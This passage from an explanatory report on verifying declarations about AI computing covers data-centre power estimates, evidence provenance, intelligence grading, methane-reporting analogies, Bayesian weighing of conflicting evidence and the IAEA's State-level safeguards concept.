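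Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference. For large training runs, one GB300, a recent Nvidia Blackwell chip, is estimated to do the work of eight to ten Ascends, so 16,000 Ascends would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s for pre-training. Cunningham concludes that the fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of the later training. The figures do not show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, and Cunningham says the company still appears to reserve Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

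The transcript therefore doesn't refute the American official, because DeepSeek could have used Nvidia chips for pre-training and Huawei chips for other work. It also doesn't support the more specific claim about Blackwells, since the Nvidia chips could have been older ones that DeepSeek bought legally. Cunningham estimates that the Huawei fleet would draw about 23 megawatts, so an analyst might find it in imagery if it were all in one place, but couldn't tell from the imagery which chips had trained V4. To establish that, a verifier would need purchase records, the logs of the training run or testimony from someone who had worked on it.

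### Protection for employees who speak up

An engineer who worked on a training run could often settle such a question briefly, but might lose their job or be sued for doing so. Recent laws reduce those risks for some employees in some places.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate if they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, provided they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover an engineer who installs chips or builds data centres, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal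 conduct.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. They can report directly to the authorities, and the Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. The directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. In the United States, senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, a bill that would protect employees nationwide.

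These protections mostly cover reports of lawbreaking or serious danger, so they are poorly suited to checking declarations about computing. Suppose an employee knows that a hall holds 20,000 chips, but the developer has voluntarily declared only 10,000 to the public. No AI law in California requires the developer to publish the number, so the employee may have no protected way to correct the false figure. If the declaration were compulsory, a false figure would be a violation that the employee could report.

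Reporting to a foreign or international verifier is even riskier. Neither SB 53 nor the directive was written for such reports, and a government hiding its own project could treat the employee as a spy.

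## How can evidence from different sources be put into a common form?

An air permit, a satellite image and a company announcement can describe the same data centre without sharing any figures. The permit lists generators, the image shows cooling equipment and the announcement gives a number of chips. Before a verifier can tell whether they agree, someone has to define the terms, convert the figures to the same units, record the source of each item and rate its reliability.

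### What the words mean

A developer might say that its new data centre is operational when an image from the same week shows two of its four halls without roofs. The two are consistent if the developer means that the first hall is running. A similar difference in meaning may explain the conflicting reports about whether Microsoft's Fairwater site was finished.

A verifier can record separate dates for the finished roof, the first grid power, the first working chips and the last planned chips, instead of using the word "operational". Imagery is the best source for the roof date and the utility is the best source for the power date, but the chip dates usually have to come from the developer or its staff.

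The term "under construction" is just as loose. Epoch AI lists a planned data centre only if work has started and it sees a significant chance that the owner will finish. A planning office might count a data centre from the day it issues a permit, and a company may describe what is standing, as the Emirati firm Khazna did when it referred to "steel structures". Totals of "planned capacity" from the three sources would therefore cover different sets of buildings.

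Even the term "data centre" needs a definition. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they run AI chips and share a hardware owner or facility operator. As a rule of thumb, "nearby" means less than 10 km apart, and the buildings don't have to be networked together. Under this definition, a developer with three halls spread over 8 km could truthfully declare one data centre, while the local building office has records of three.

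The definition also has to specify whose data centre it is. Amazon owns the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI lists as "Anthropic-Amazon" with 818,000 H100-equivalents. If both companies declared it, a verifier adding up their declarations would count its chips twice. A declaration form needs separate entries for the owner, operator and user.

### Converting generators, cooling and chips

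Three pieces of evidence describe a hypothetical American data centre. Its air permit lists 45 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each. A satellite image shows 60 chillers, which an analyst estimates can each remove 2 megawatts of heat. The developer says the site has "40,000 GB200s", a recent Nvidia product.

- The generators add up to 112.5 megawatts. Operators often install enough backup to carry the whole site at its peak, so the verifier divides by a peak PUE of 1.2 and gets about 94 megawatts of IT power.
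- The chillers can remove 120 megawatts of heat. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the formula described earlier gives about 109 megawatts.
- If the developer means 40,000 B200 chips, each accounts for about 2.09 kilowatts of IT power, which makes about 84 megawatts.

To get H100-equivalents, the verifier assumes that the site is full of B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

| Source | Reported figure | IT power | H100-equivalents |
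|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 112.5 MW of generators | 94 MW | 112,000 |
| Image | 120 MW of cooling | 109 MW | 131,000 |
| Developer | 40,000 "GB200s" | 84 MW | 100,000 |

The generator figure could be far too low. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much less than a site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. If these generators could carry only 60% of the load, the site would have 156 megawatts of IT power. If some of the generators are spares, the estimate should be lower. The chiller estimate could range from 78 to 153 megawatts, given Epoch AI's usual error of up to a factor of 1.4.

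The developer's figure could be off by a factor of two, although it looks the most exact. Strictly, a GB200 is a module that contains two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 cabinet holds 36 modules. In Epoch AI's experience, an industry source that reports "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s. If this developer meant modules, it has 80,000 B200s, which need about 167 megawatts and are equivalent to about 200,000 H100s.

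Converting to H100-equivalents adds another error to the first two rows, because the type of chip can't be determined from generators or chillers. By Epoch AI's figures, Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and New Carlisle, where Amazon can install its own chips, has about 790. At New Carlisle's ratio, the 109 megawatts estimated from the image would correspond to only 86,000 H100-equivalents. The permit and image rows also rely on the same assumption about B200s, so an error in it would make both wrong. It is safer to compare the sources in megawatts and convert to H100-equivalents afterwards.

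Two other mismatches are easy to miss. Nvidia normally advertises its chips' speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic and doubles the stated speed. An analyst who used that figure for the B200 and the ordinary one for the H100 would double every estimate in the last column. A utility bill records average consumption, which Epoch AI puts at 60–80% of capacity for the sites it covers, so a bill that averages 75 megawatts could fit a site with a capacity of 100 megawatts.

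Epoch AI converted six pieces of evidence about the power of the Abilene data centre into megawatts per building. Some were direct reports, and others were Epoch AI's own estimates from cooling and chips. The results ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, so the highest was 37% above the lowest.

### Who made the record, and has anyone changed it?

If a verifier writes down "112.5 MW, air permit" and throws away the document, and the developer later amends the permit, nobody will be able to tell whether the verifier misread the old version or the developer changed its plans.

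War crimes investigators who use online material have the same problem. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the United Nations' human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, sets out how to deal with it. For evidence that may go to court, the minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Investigators should ideally also save any embedded images and metadata, and record who collected the item, when and from which machine.

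The investigator should then compute a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the file. If anyone later changes even one character of the file, its hash will no longer match. The investigator keeps the original untouched, works on a copy, and logs everyone who handles either. The protocol also recommends keeping at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one in a different place.

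All this shows only that the file has not changed since it was collected. If the IAEA had hashed the Niger documents on arrival, the hash would have shown only that the forgeries had not been altered since then. The protocol therefore treats verification as a separate stage, in which investigators examine the source, the file and its content and check that they are consistent. It also advises them to write "first copy found online" instead of "first copy online", because the original may have been removed. Even the first copy posted online may not be the origin of an image, since people could have shared it in private messages before then.

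Satellite images need the same care, because AI can generate fake ones, like the one on the protocol's cover. A verifier is better off ordering an image from the satellite's operator than copying one from social media. For an important finding, the verifier could also ask a second operator to photograph the same place.

The provenance record should also list the other evidence used to produce a figure. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chip ownership partly from its analysis of xAI's data centres. If it then used the ownership figure to estimate what those data centres contain, its reasoning would be circular. Epoch AI says it avoids this by relying only on the parts of the ownership data that have other sources. An outsider who found the two figures in separate databases could easily mistake them for independent evidence.

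### Grading the source, the content and the conclusion

The intelligence grading mentioned earlier usually consists of a letter and a number. In NATO's version, the letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the number rates the content from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 are for sources and content that can't be judged. A report of 10,000 undeclared chips from an engineer who has usually been right might be graded B3 if nothing else supports or contradicts it. An anonymous post that fits the shipping records might be graded F2.

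In practice, people tend to let one grade decide the other. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (J. D. Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) found that 87% of reports from US Army exercises had matching grades, such as B2 or C3. The second grade then adds almost nothing. Officers also disagree about what the grades mean. In *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), army officers translated the grades into probabilities, and their answers varied widely. These are old studies of soldiers' reports, and data-centre analysts might do better, but a verifier could easily take the precaution of having one analyst grade the source without seeing what it reported while another grades the content.

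Conclusions need a common scale too. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, gives each of seven terms a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested these terms on 924 people online. Participants read statements containing the terms and gave the probability they thought the writer meant. When they weren't shown the official ranges, 32% of their answers fell inside them. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised that to 66%, while making the table available at a click helped very little. Like most of the ministers and journalists who would read a verifier's report,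 the participants weren't trained analysts. Since about a third of the answers fell outside the range even when it was printed beside the term, a verifier should probably give the number first and treat the word as optional.

The directive distinguishes probability from confidence, which describes how good the underlying evidence is. An analyst could judge from one blurred image, or from a year of electricity bills, that a hall is 70% likely to be running. The probability is the same in both cases, but a single new image could overturn the judgement based on the blurred image.

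### How oil companies report methane

The oil and gas industry already applies much of this on a large scale. In 2020, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0) with the European Commission and a group of companies. Members report each year how much methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, escapes from their wells, pipelines and plants. They also have to show how they arrived at the figure, on a scale of five levels:

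- At Levels 1 and 2, the company multiplies its activity by generic emission factors, first for an asset as a whole and then by broad category.
- At Level 3, it does this for each type of source, such as compressors, OGMP 2.0 (2024) explains, but the factors are still not specific to the asset.
- At Level 4, it uses measurements, engineering calculations or simulations of its own equipment.
- At Level 5, it also measures the whole site and reconciles the result with the Level 4 total.

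Suppose a gas plant's listed sources add up to 40 kg of methane an hour, but a drone flying round the plant measures 65 kg. The company has to work out whether the gap is measurement error or an unlisted leak. According to OGMP 2.0 (2025), it must then give a single best estimate with its uncertainty and account for the discrepancy. Reconciling the two figures therefore checks whether the list of sources is complete, as well as whether the figures are correct. For pipelines, according to OGMP 2.0 (2026), the purpose of reconciliation is to make sure that the company has detected all potential sources. The company must also document why it chose its measurement method and the method's limits.

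Companies have three years to bring the sites they operate up to this standard and five years for sites that their partners operate. UNEP's staff check the plans and the reported data. By 12 November 2026 the partnership had 164 member companies, which produce 43% of the world's oil and gas, according to a UNEP statement in Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). ABC Color's *Más de 160 empresas comunican un 69 % de emisiones de metano* (2026) reports that the share of world production at Level 5 rose from 7% to 16% in a year. Members now base 69% of their reported emissions on measurements.

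Participation in OGMP 2.0 is very uneven across countries. Its members produce 99% of Norway's oil and gas, half of the United States' and none of Saudi Arabia's, Iran's or Kuwait's (OGMP 2.0, 2026).

It is harder to tell whether better reporting has reduced emissions. Sites at Level 5 reported a methane intensity one-tenth to one-twentieth of estimates of the world average, but companies with clean sites have the least to lose by measuring them. Better measurement can also raise a company's reported emissions, because it finds leaks that earlier estimates missed. Worldwide, the International Energy Agency found no sign of a fall in 2025 (*No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*).

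UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory runs the partnership and also operates an alert system that uses more than 35 satellites to look for large plumes. The system notifies the government and operator responsible, whether or not the company is a member. New data from the monitoring organisation Carbon Mapper (2026) can reveal leaks as small as 100 kg an hour, but would still miss the gas plant in the example.

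WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the observatory had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, but only 13% had received any response. Nine months earlier, IISD's *UN report calls for scaling action on methane through data driven solutions* put the response rate at 12%. By November the observatory had confirmed action on 46 major sources. One source can trigger many alerts, so dividing 46 by 5,000 doesn't give a repair rate.

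### What AI developers could copy

Developers could adopt the levels almost unchanged. At the lowest level, a developer would publish one estimate of its total compute. At the highest, it would list the chips at each site and reconcile the power they need with the utility's records. Readers could then see how much work went into each number. A developer would also have to explain a gap between 84 and 109 megawatts before anyone made an accusation.

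The partnership also expects members to press their partners to measure sites that the members don't operate. A developer could likewise be expected to get meter readings from its landlord. The partnership requires each emission source to be counted in only one category, and a similar rule for rented chips would prevent the double counting at New Carlisle.

A voluntary scheme can also provide a basis for law. OGMP 2.0 (2026) has published a guide for governments that want to write its reporting into their methane rules. Binding rules need precise wording, but new studies, better technology and members' experience had shown that parts of the 2020 framework were ambiguous. OGMP 2.0's *Use of Site-level Technology and Acceptable L4 Methods* (2026) clarifies some of these parts, partly because regulations are adopting the framework. Definitions for AI would need revising more often because the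 hardware changes every year or two.

The biggest difference between verifying methane emissions and verifying AI development is that methane itself does the harm, so measuring it answers the main question. Electricity use is only a sign of computing, so a developer could fully reconcile its chips with its power use and still conceal what it had trained. Gas companies also have a reason to find methane leaks, because most are accidents that waste gas they could have sold. But a developer that wanted to hide a cluster would leave its chips out of the inventory and the building's meter out of the reconciliation.

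Two of the partnership's rules would be risky for AI. Member companies sit on its governing body, which makes decisions by consensus, so they can block a stricter standard. Companies also need to reach Level 5 only at the sites that produce 95% of their emissions, which is sensible for methane because the remaining leaks add little to global warming. But if a developer had a million H100-equivalents, the other 5% would be 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days when training in 8 bits at full theoretical speed.

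## How is conflicting evidence weighed to reach one judgement?

Figures rarely agree, even when they are in the same units. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas data centre that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. It settled on 147 rather than the midpoint of the range, which is about 165.

### Why Epoch AI did not take an average

Besides its own estimates from cooling and chips, Epoch AI had a report by Crusoe (which built the site), an air permit application and a contractor's description of the substations. These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses:

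- An air permit shows how much backup power the applicant planned, but plans go out of date.
- Cooling equipment in a recent image is really there, but the power estimate derived from it has a wide margin of error.
- A calculation from the number of chips is more trustworthy than one from cooling, in Epoch AI's view, but analysts seldom know the number.
- A substation gives only a rough upper limit, because the owner may have built it with later expansion in mind.

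The standard statistical method for combining conflicting estimates weights each one by the inverse square of its typical error, so more reliable estimates have more influence. Suppose one estimate of 146 megawatts is usually right to within a factor of 1.1, and another of 190 megawatts only to within a factor of 1.4. The first gets about twelve times the weight of the second, and the combined estimate is 149 megawatts. A simple average would weight them equally and give 168.

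insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) reports Crusoe's figure of up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building. If that means 50,000 B200 chips, as it usually does, a building would need about 104 megawatts of IT power, or 146 megawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. If Crusoe meant modules with two chips each, a building would need about 290 megawatts, far more than any of the six estimates. The other evidence therefore supports the first reading.

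Some figures seem to conflict because they measure different things. The same announcement gives 1.2 gigawatts for all eight buildings, or 150 megawatts each, but only "200+ megawatts" for the first two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that reports about the Stargate sites sometimes give IT power and sometimes total power. A building with just over 100 megawatts of IT power could easily draw about 150 in total, so both figures may be right.

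Oracle, which owns the chips, later provided a partial check. In September 2026 it told investors that six buildings had 618 megawatts, or 103 each. Epoch AI notes that this matches the IT power Crusoe had reported. However, Oracle may have taken the number from Crusoe, in which case the match shows only that the two companies' figures are consistent.

Epoch AI doesn't always rank one kind of source above another. In September 2025, Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase was live. An image from four days earlier showed cars neatly parked at Building 1, but trucks and construction equipment at Building 2. Epoch AI gave more weight to the image and dated the start of operations at Building 2 to December.

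The following April, Epoch AI gave more weight to a company's statement than to an image. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete in an overhead image, and on 17 April Epoch AI counted them as operational. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at the site, about the IT power of two buildings, not four. Epoch AI has since moved the estimated start of Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May. Oracle was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to understate its progress, while the image could not show whether the chips were running.

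### Putting numbers on a suspicion

In each of these cases, Epoch AI had to ask how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. Bayes' rule does this with numbers:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that a declaration is false divided by the probability that it is true. A 5% probability that it is false means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the declaration is false, divided by its probability if the declaration is true. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change the odds.

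Suppose a developer declares 150 megawatts of IT power and an analyst estimates 210 from an image. The verifier worries that the true figure is 225 megawatts, or 50% more than declared, and gave this a 5% chance before seeing the image.

The likelihood ratio depends on how accurate such estimates are. By Epoch AI's reckoning, described earlier, 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are lognormal, the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. The relative likelihood of an estimate is then:

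exp(−z² / 2), where z = ln(estimate / true value) / 0.263

The constant 0.263 puts 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the true value is 150 megawatts, z is 1.28 and the likelihood is 0.44. If it is 225 megawatts, z is −0.26 and the likelihood is 0.97. The likelihood is therefore 0.97 / 0.44, or about 2.2, times as high for the higher figure. This raises the odds of the higher figure from 1:19 to 2.2:19, a probability of about 10%.

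That change is small, even though the image seems to show 60 undeclared megawatts, because a truthful developer could easily get such an estimate by chance. The image would favour even an alternative of exactly 210 megawatts over the declaration by only 2.3 to 1. With an alternative of 300 megawatts, it would slightly favour the declaration. A verifier should therefore choose the alternative before looking at the image, so that it can't pick whichever one makes the developer look worst.

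Next, the verifier obtains a record from the electricity company. Suppose this record is four times as likely if the site has 225 megawatts as if it has 150, and its errors are independent of those in the imagery estimate. The odds that the site has 225 megawatts become 8.8 to 19, a probability of about 32%. The suspicion is now serious, but the declaration is still about twice as likely to be true as false.

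### When one source repeats another

The verifier can multiply the two ratios only because the sources are independent. Suppose the utility record turns out to be a figure that a consultant copied from the imagery estimate. The consultant would have written 210 megawatts whether the site had 150 or 225, so the record's likelihood ratio is 1 and the suspicion stays at 10%.

Often the verifier won't know whether someone copied a figure, and this doubt can remove most of a record's value as evidence. Suppose an independent record would look suspicious 80% of the time at an oversized site and 20% of the time at a truthful one, which is the same ratio of 4 to 1. If there is an even chance that the record is a copy, and a copy would look suspicious at either site, the probabilities become 90% and 60%. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the estimated probability that the site is oversized rises only from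 10% to about 15%.

Two sources can also share an error when neither copied the other, as two satellite images would if the owner had installed spare chillers.

### False alarms

A verifier that checks many sites will find some large discrepancies by chance. With the same error as before, 10% of estimates will be at least 1.4 times the true value. If the owners of all 86 sites in Epoch AI's September database had declared their power truthfully, the estimates for about nine sites would still be at least 1.4 times the declared power.

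According to Hibbs and colleagues, the IAEA aims to keep the probability of detection "as high as possible" and the probability of a false alarm "as low as possible". Without better measurements, a verifier can improve one only by making the other worse. The table shows this trade-off at different thresholds.

| Threshold (estimate divided by declaration) | False alarms among 86 truthful sites | Chance of flagging a site 1.5 times as large as declared | Chance of flagging a site twice as large as declared |
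|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | About 9 | 60% | 91% |
| 1.6 | About 3 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 | About 1 | 24% | 66% |

Suppose four of the 86 sites really have 1.5 times their declared power. A threshold of 1.4 would flag two or three of them, along with about eight sites that were declared accurately. If the verifier accused every developer it flagged, it would be wrong about three times in four.

The list of flagged sites is still useful because it narrows 86 sites to about 11 that deserve a closer look. The verifier could spend its money on utility records and fresh images for those sites.

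### Why a question should come before an accusation

A verifier that wants to be 95% sure before it accuses anyone needs odds of 19 to 1. If it starts out 5% sure, it needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361 to 1 to reach those odds. The image and the independent utility record together provide only 8.8 to 1.

The verifier could get much of the missing information by asking the developer, as the IAEA asks a state. In the example, the developer might reply that a third of the chillers are spares. The verifier could then ask for the cooling design, the purchase orders and permission to see which units run on a hot day.

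Suppose a truthful developer could produce convincing documents 90% of the time, and a dishonest one 15% of the time. If the documents are convincing, suspicion falls from 32% to about 7%. If the developer can't produce them, it rises to about 80%. Either result is more useful than another image of the same chillers. An answer without documents would have a likelihood ratio much closer to 1, because a dishonest developer can say "they're spares" as easily as an honest one.

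Asking also does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. The developer spends a few days finding documents, whereas a false accusation could damage its business and make other developers less willing to cooperate.

### Expert judgement and competing hypotheses

Epoch AI's choice of 147 megawatts and the IAEA's conclusion about a state are both expert judgements of the evidence as a whole, not direct outputs of a formula. Experts can notice explanations that nobody had listed, as Epoch AI's analysts did when their cooling model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for Fairwater. But an outsider may find it hard to see how much weight the experts gave each item, or whether they counted the same evidence twice.

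Intelligence agencies have tried to make such judgements more systematic with a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst gives each explanation a column and each piece of evidence a row, then rates how consistent each piece is with each explanation, from −2 to +2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

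Here is what ACH might look like for the invented site:

| Evidence | True figure is 150 MW | True figure is 225 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery estimate of 210 MW | −1 | +1 |
| Suspicious utility record | −1 | +1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | 0 |

ACH ranks the false declaration first, although Bayes' rule gives it a probability of only 32%. The matrix has no place for the initial probability of 5%. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH can depart from Bayes' rule when the explanations start with very unequal probabilities. A verifier would normally face this situation if most declarations are true. A copied record also gets its own row in the matrix unless the analyst spots the copying.

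Both the American and British governments have recommended analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in handbooks for analysts, but it has rarely been tested well. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to be trained in ACH and use it, or to work however they liked. The analysts had to estimate the probability that a fictional person belonged to each of four tribes. They knew how common each tribe was, and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe.

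The analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. With only 25 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment found no evidence that ACH improved accuracy. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it, so unaided expert judgement did badly too.

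ACH helped analysts recognise which clues were most informative, but it did not make their probabilities more accurate. Simple arithmetic did, as adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and groups of two or three were enough to get most of the benefit of averaging.

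These analysts had only 14 months of experience on average, and the exercise gave them exact probabilities that a real verifier wouldn't have. Even so, a verifier could easily have two or three people judge the evidence separately, check that each person's probabilities add up, and average them.

### Bayesian networks

Bayes' rule is easy to apply by hand to two pieces of evidence, but not to twenty that partly depend on each other. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows those dependencies. Each node represents something uncertain, such as the site's true power, and arrows connect it to whatever it affects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters a new observation, software updates the probabilities of the other nodes.

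In the invented case, arrows would run from the true power to the imagery estimate and to the utility record. If the consultant copied the estimate, the analyst would instead draw the arrow to the record from the estimate, so that the network no longer counted the same evidence twice. This works only if the analyst knows about the copying or includes it as a possibility.

*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) applies the method to a fictional arms-control inspection. The host country presents a closed box and declares that it contains a nuclear weapon. Inspectors may not look inside, because they could learn the weapon's design. Instead, they use a detector that shows a green light if it finds plutonium of the expected composition and a red light otherwise. The host country could tamper with the detector, put a substitute plutonium source in the box, or both. Inspectors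 can take some unused detectors away and check them for tampering.

The network combines the choice of detectors, their error rates, the inspectors' skill and the ways of cheating. Some of its probabilities came from experiments with a real detector, but Beaumont and Huth admit they chose others somewhat arbitrarily.

Beaumont and Huth therefore replaced the probabilities of the cheating methods with unknowns and calculated the lowest and highest results the model allowed. The overall probability of finding a tampered detector ranged from almost zero to 19.7%. It was close to zero when a cheating host relied only on a substitute source, because there was then no tampering to find. They could therefore recommend, without knowing how the host would cheat, that inspectors also monitor the entrances for radioactive material.

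The case study shows that the calculations work and can reveal a gap in an inspection plan. It doesn't test whether the network's probabilities are accurate, because the inspection was invented and had no real outcomes to compare them with.

Networks also take skill to build. *BARD*, which describes software for building them in groups, notes that the usual tools require substantial training but don't provide it. Users of the software first build their own networks, then see one another's and revise. The developers report that building networks improved individuals' reasoning about probabilities by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. In another experiment, even a little exchange between users improved the structure of their networks by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

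These results are more encouraging than those for ACH, but they come from the software's developers, and the tests of the two methods differed. Neither set of experiments used evidence about real treaty compliance. For a single site with three or four sources, applying Bayes' rule by hand would probably be enough. A network makes more sense for a company with many sites, where one mistaken assumption about chips could affect dozens of estimates.

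### Are the probabilities just guesses?

In the invented case, nobody measured the initial 5% suspicion or the 4 to 1 ratio for the utility record. A critic could reasonably object that multiplying these guesses produces another guess that looks more scientific than it is.

Experts who avoid numbers still have to make these guesses. Someone who calls a discrepancy "concerning" is assuming something about how often truthful sites show one. If they write the assumption down as a number, others can challenge it. Data can also replace some of the guesses. For example, a verifier could collect utility records from sites whose capacity it has already confirmed and count how often those records look suspicious. The initial suspicion would be much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many false declarations have gone unnoticed.

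Beaumont and Huth's answer is to use a range for each uncertain number and see whether the conclusion changes. For the invented site, the initial suspicion makes a big difference:

| Initial suspicion | After the image | After an independent utility record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 35% | 69% |

If the ratio for the utility record could also be anywhere from 2 to 8, the final probability ranges from about 4% to 81%. That range is too wide to show whether the developer is honest. But all of it is below the 95% needed for an accusation, and even a 4% chance of 75 undeclared megawatts could justify asking the developer about it. So the verifier can decide what to do next without settling on one probability.

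The initial suspicion is also a political problem, because an international verifier could hardly announce that it considers one country's developers four times as likely to lie as another's. It could instead publish only the likelihood ratio, 8.8 to 1 in this case, and let each government apply its own initial suspicion. Rival governments might still reach different conclusions, but they could see whether they disagreed about the evidence or about the initial suspicion.

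Ranges don't help if the list of explanations omits the true one, and they may be too wide to be useful when the question is whether a hidden site exists. *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities* (Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi, 2018) describes the IAEA's conclusion that a state has no undeclared activities as an inductive inference. The agency's checks found nothing, so it judges that further checks would find nothing either.

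To judge how strong that inference is, the agency would need to know what signs a hidden activity leaves, how well each tool detects them, and how much of the possible area its staff can search. Pabian and colleagues think that the effectiveness of open-source searches for undeclared nuclear activities is still unknown, and that deliberate concealment would reduce it. The effectiveness of searches for hidden data centres is also unknown. Until a verifier knows how likely its search is to find one, it cannot judge how strongly an empty result suggests that there are none.

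## Should the judgement be about a chip, a data centre, a developer or a state?

Before a verifier searches for hidden sites, it has to decide whose sites it is looking for. Its unit of analysis, the thing it reaches a conclusion about, could be one data centre, everything a company uses or everything in a country. The IAEA changed its unit from the nuclear facility to the whole state, and several governments objected.

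### How the IAEA came to judge whole states

The agency's earliest agreements covered only listed items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel. Comprehensive agreements followed in the 1970s, but inspectors still concentrated on what states had declared. According to Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, the first annual safeguards report found that none of the 40 states inspected in 1976 had diverted a significant quantity of "safeguarded nuclear material". That finding did not cover material the agency did not know about.

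By 1991, IAEA inspectors followed criteria in 13 chapters, which covered different types of facility and other places that hold nuclear material. A given type of reactor got the same inspections wherever it was. Herman Nackaerts, a later head of safeguards, called this a "one-size-fits-all approach". *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that Nackaerts thought the agency had spent much effort on states that showed no sign of cheating, while others slipped "under our radar".

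After the discovery in Iraq, the agency began to consider each state as a whole. It introduced customised plans for individual states in 2001 and first used the term "State-level concept" in its report for 2004. It also moved from drawing conclusions about material at individual facilities to drawing a conclusion about each state.

Suppose two states have identical reactors, but only one has chemists who know how to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Under the old criteria, both reactors would get the same inspections. Under the State-level concept, the agency would also search harder for a hidden reprocessing plant in the state with the chemists. It might take samples at research institutes, as the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) suggests.

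The concept made the most difference in states with the broader conclusion, where the agency no longer had to cover every acquisition path every year. In other states with comprehensive agreements, the old criteria still largely determined how much inspection a declared facility received. The agency had customised plans for 53 states in 2013 and, according to NTI, for 132 by the end of 2019.

### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

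At a closed board meeting in June 2012, Russia called the State-level approach discriminatory, and Iran wanted the agency to go back to strict material accounting. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland were among the states that asked what the approach meant in practice. Argentina and Brazil had not accepted the additional protocol, and Hibbs suggests they feared the agency would ask for access that only the protocol allowed.

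The critics worried most about which characteristics of a state the agency would consider. At a treaty meeting that April, one European country had proposed considering whether a state was a democracy. The proposal was not adopted, but Russia asked for a full list of the factors the agency intended to use. Some governments also thought it unfair to consider the quality of a state's own system for tracking nuclear material, because developing countries were the least likely to have an advanced one.

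Russia also objected to the use of other governments' intelligence. Its representative, Grigory Berdennikov, complained in 2014 that the agency seemed to expect states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". (The Secretariat is the agency's staff.) Western countries had supplied nearly all the intelligence about Iran's suspected weapons work, and Russian officials feared that the agency could become a tool of the United States and its allies. But Hibbs (2014) points out in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that Russia had supplied such information too. In the early 1990s it disclosed weapons-related activities in South Africa, and in 2002 it gave the agency information that contradicted American claims about Iraq. This suggests that Russia objected less to outside information than to the West's dominance in supplying it.

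The Secretariat replied that every state with a comprehensive agreement faced the same basic objectives. It said the agency's effort differed because states had different facilities and technical abilities, and that the agency would not use the factors to grade states and would not take politics into account. In 2014 the IAEA added that the concept created no new rights or obligations. It also said it would judge a state's cooperation by evidence such as how promptly the state reported, answered questions and issued visas to inspectors.

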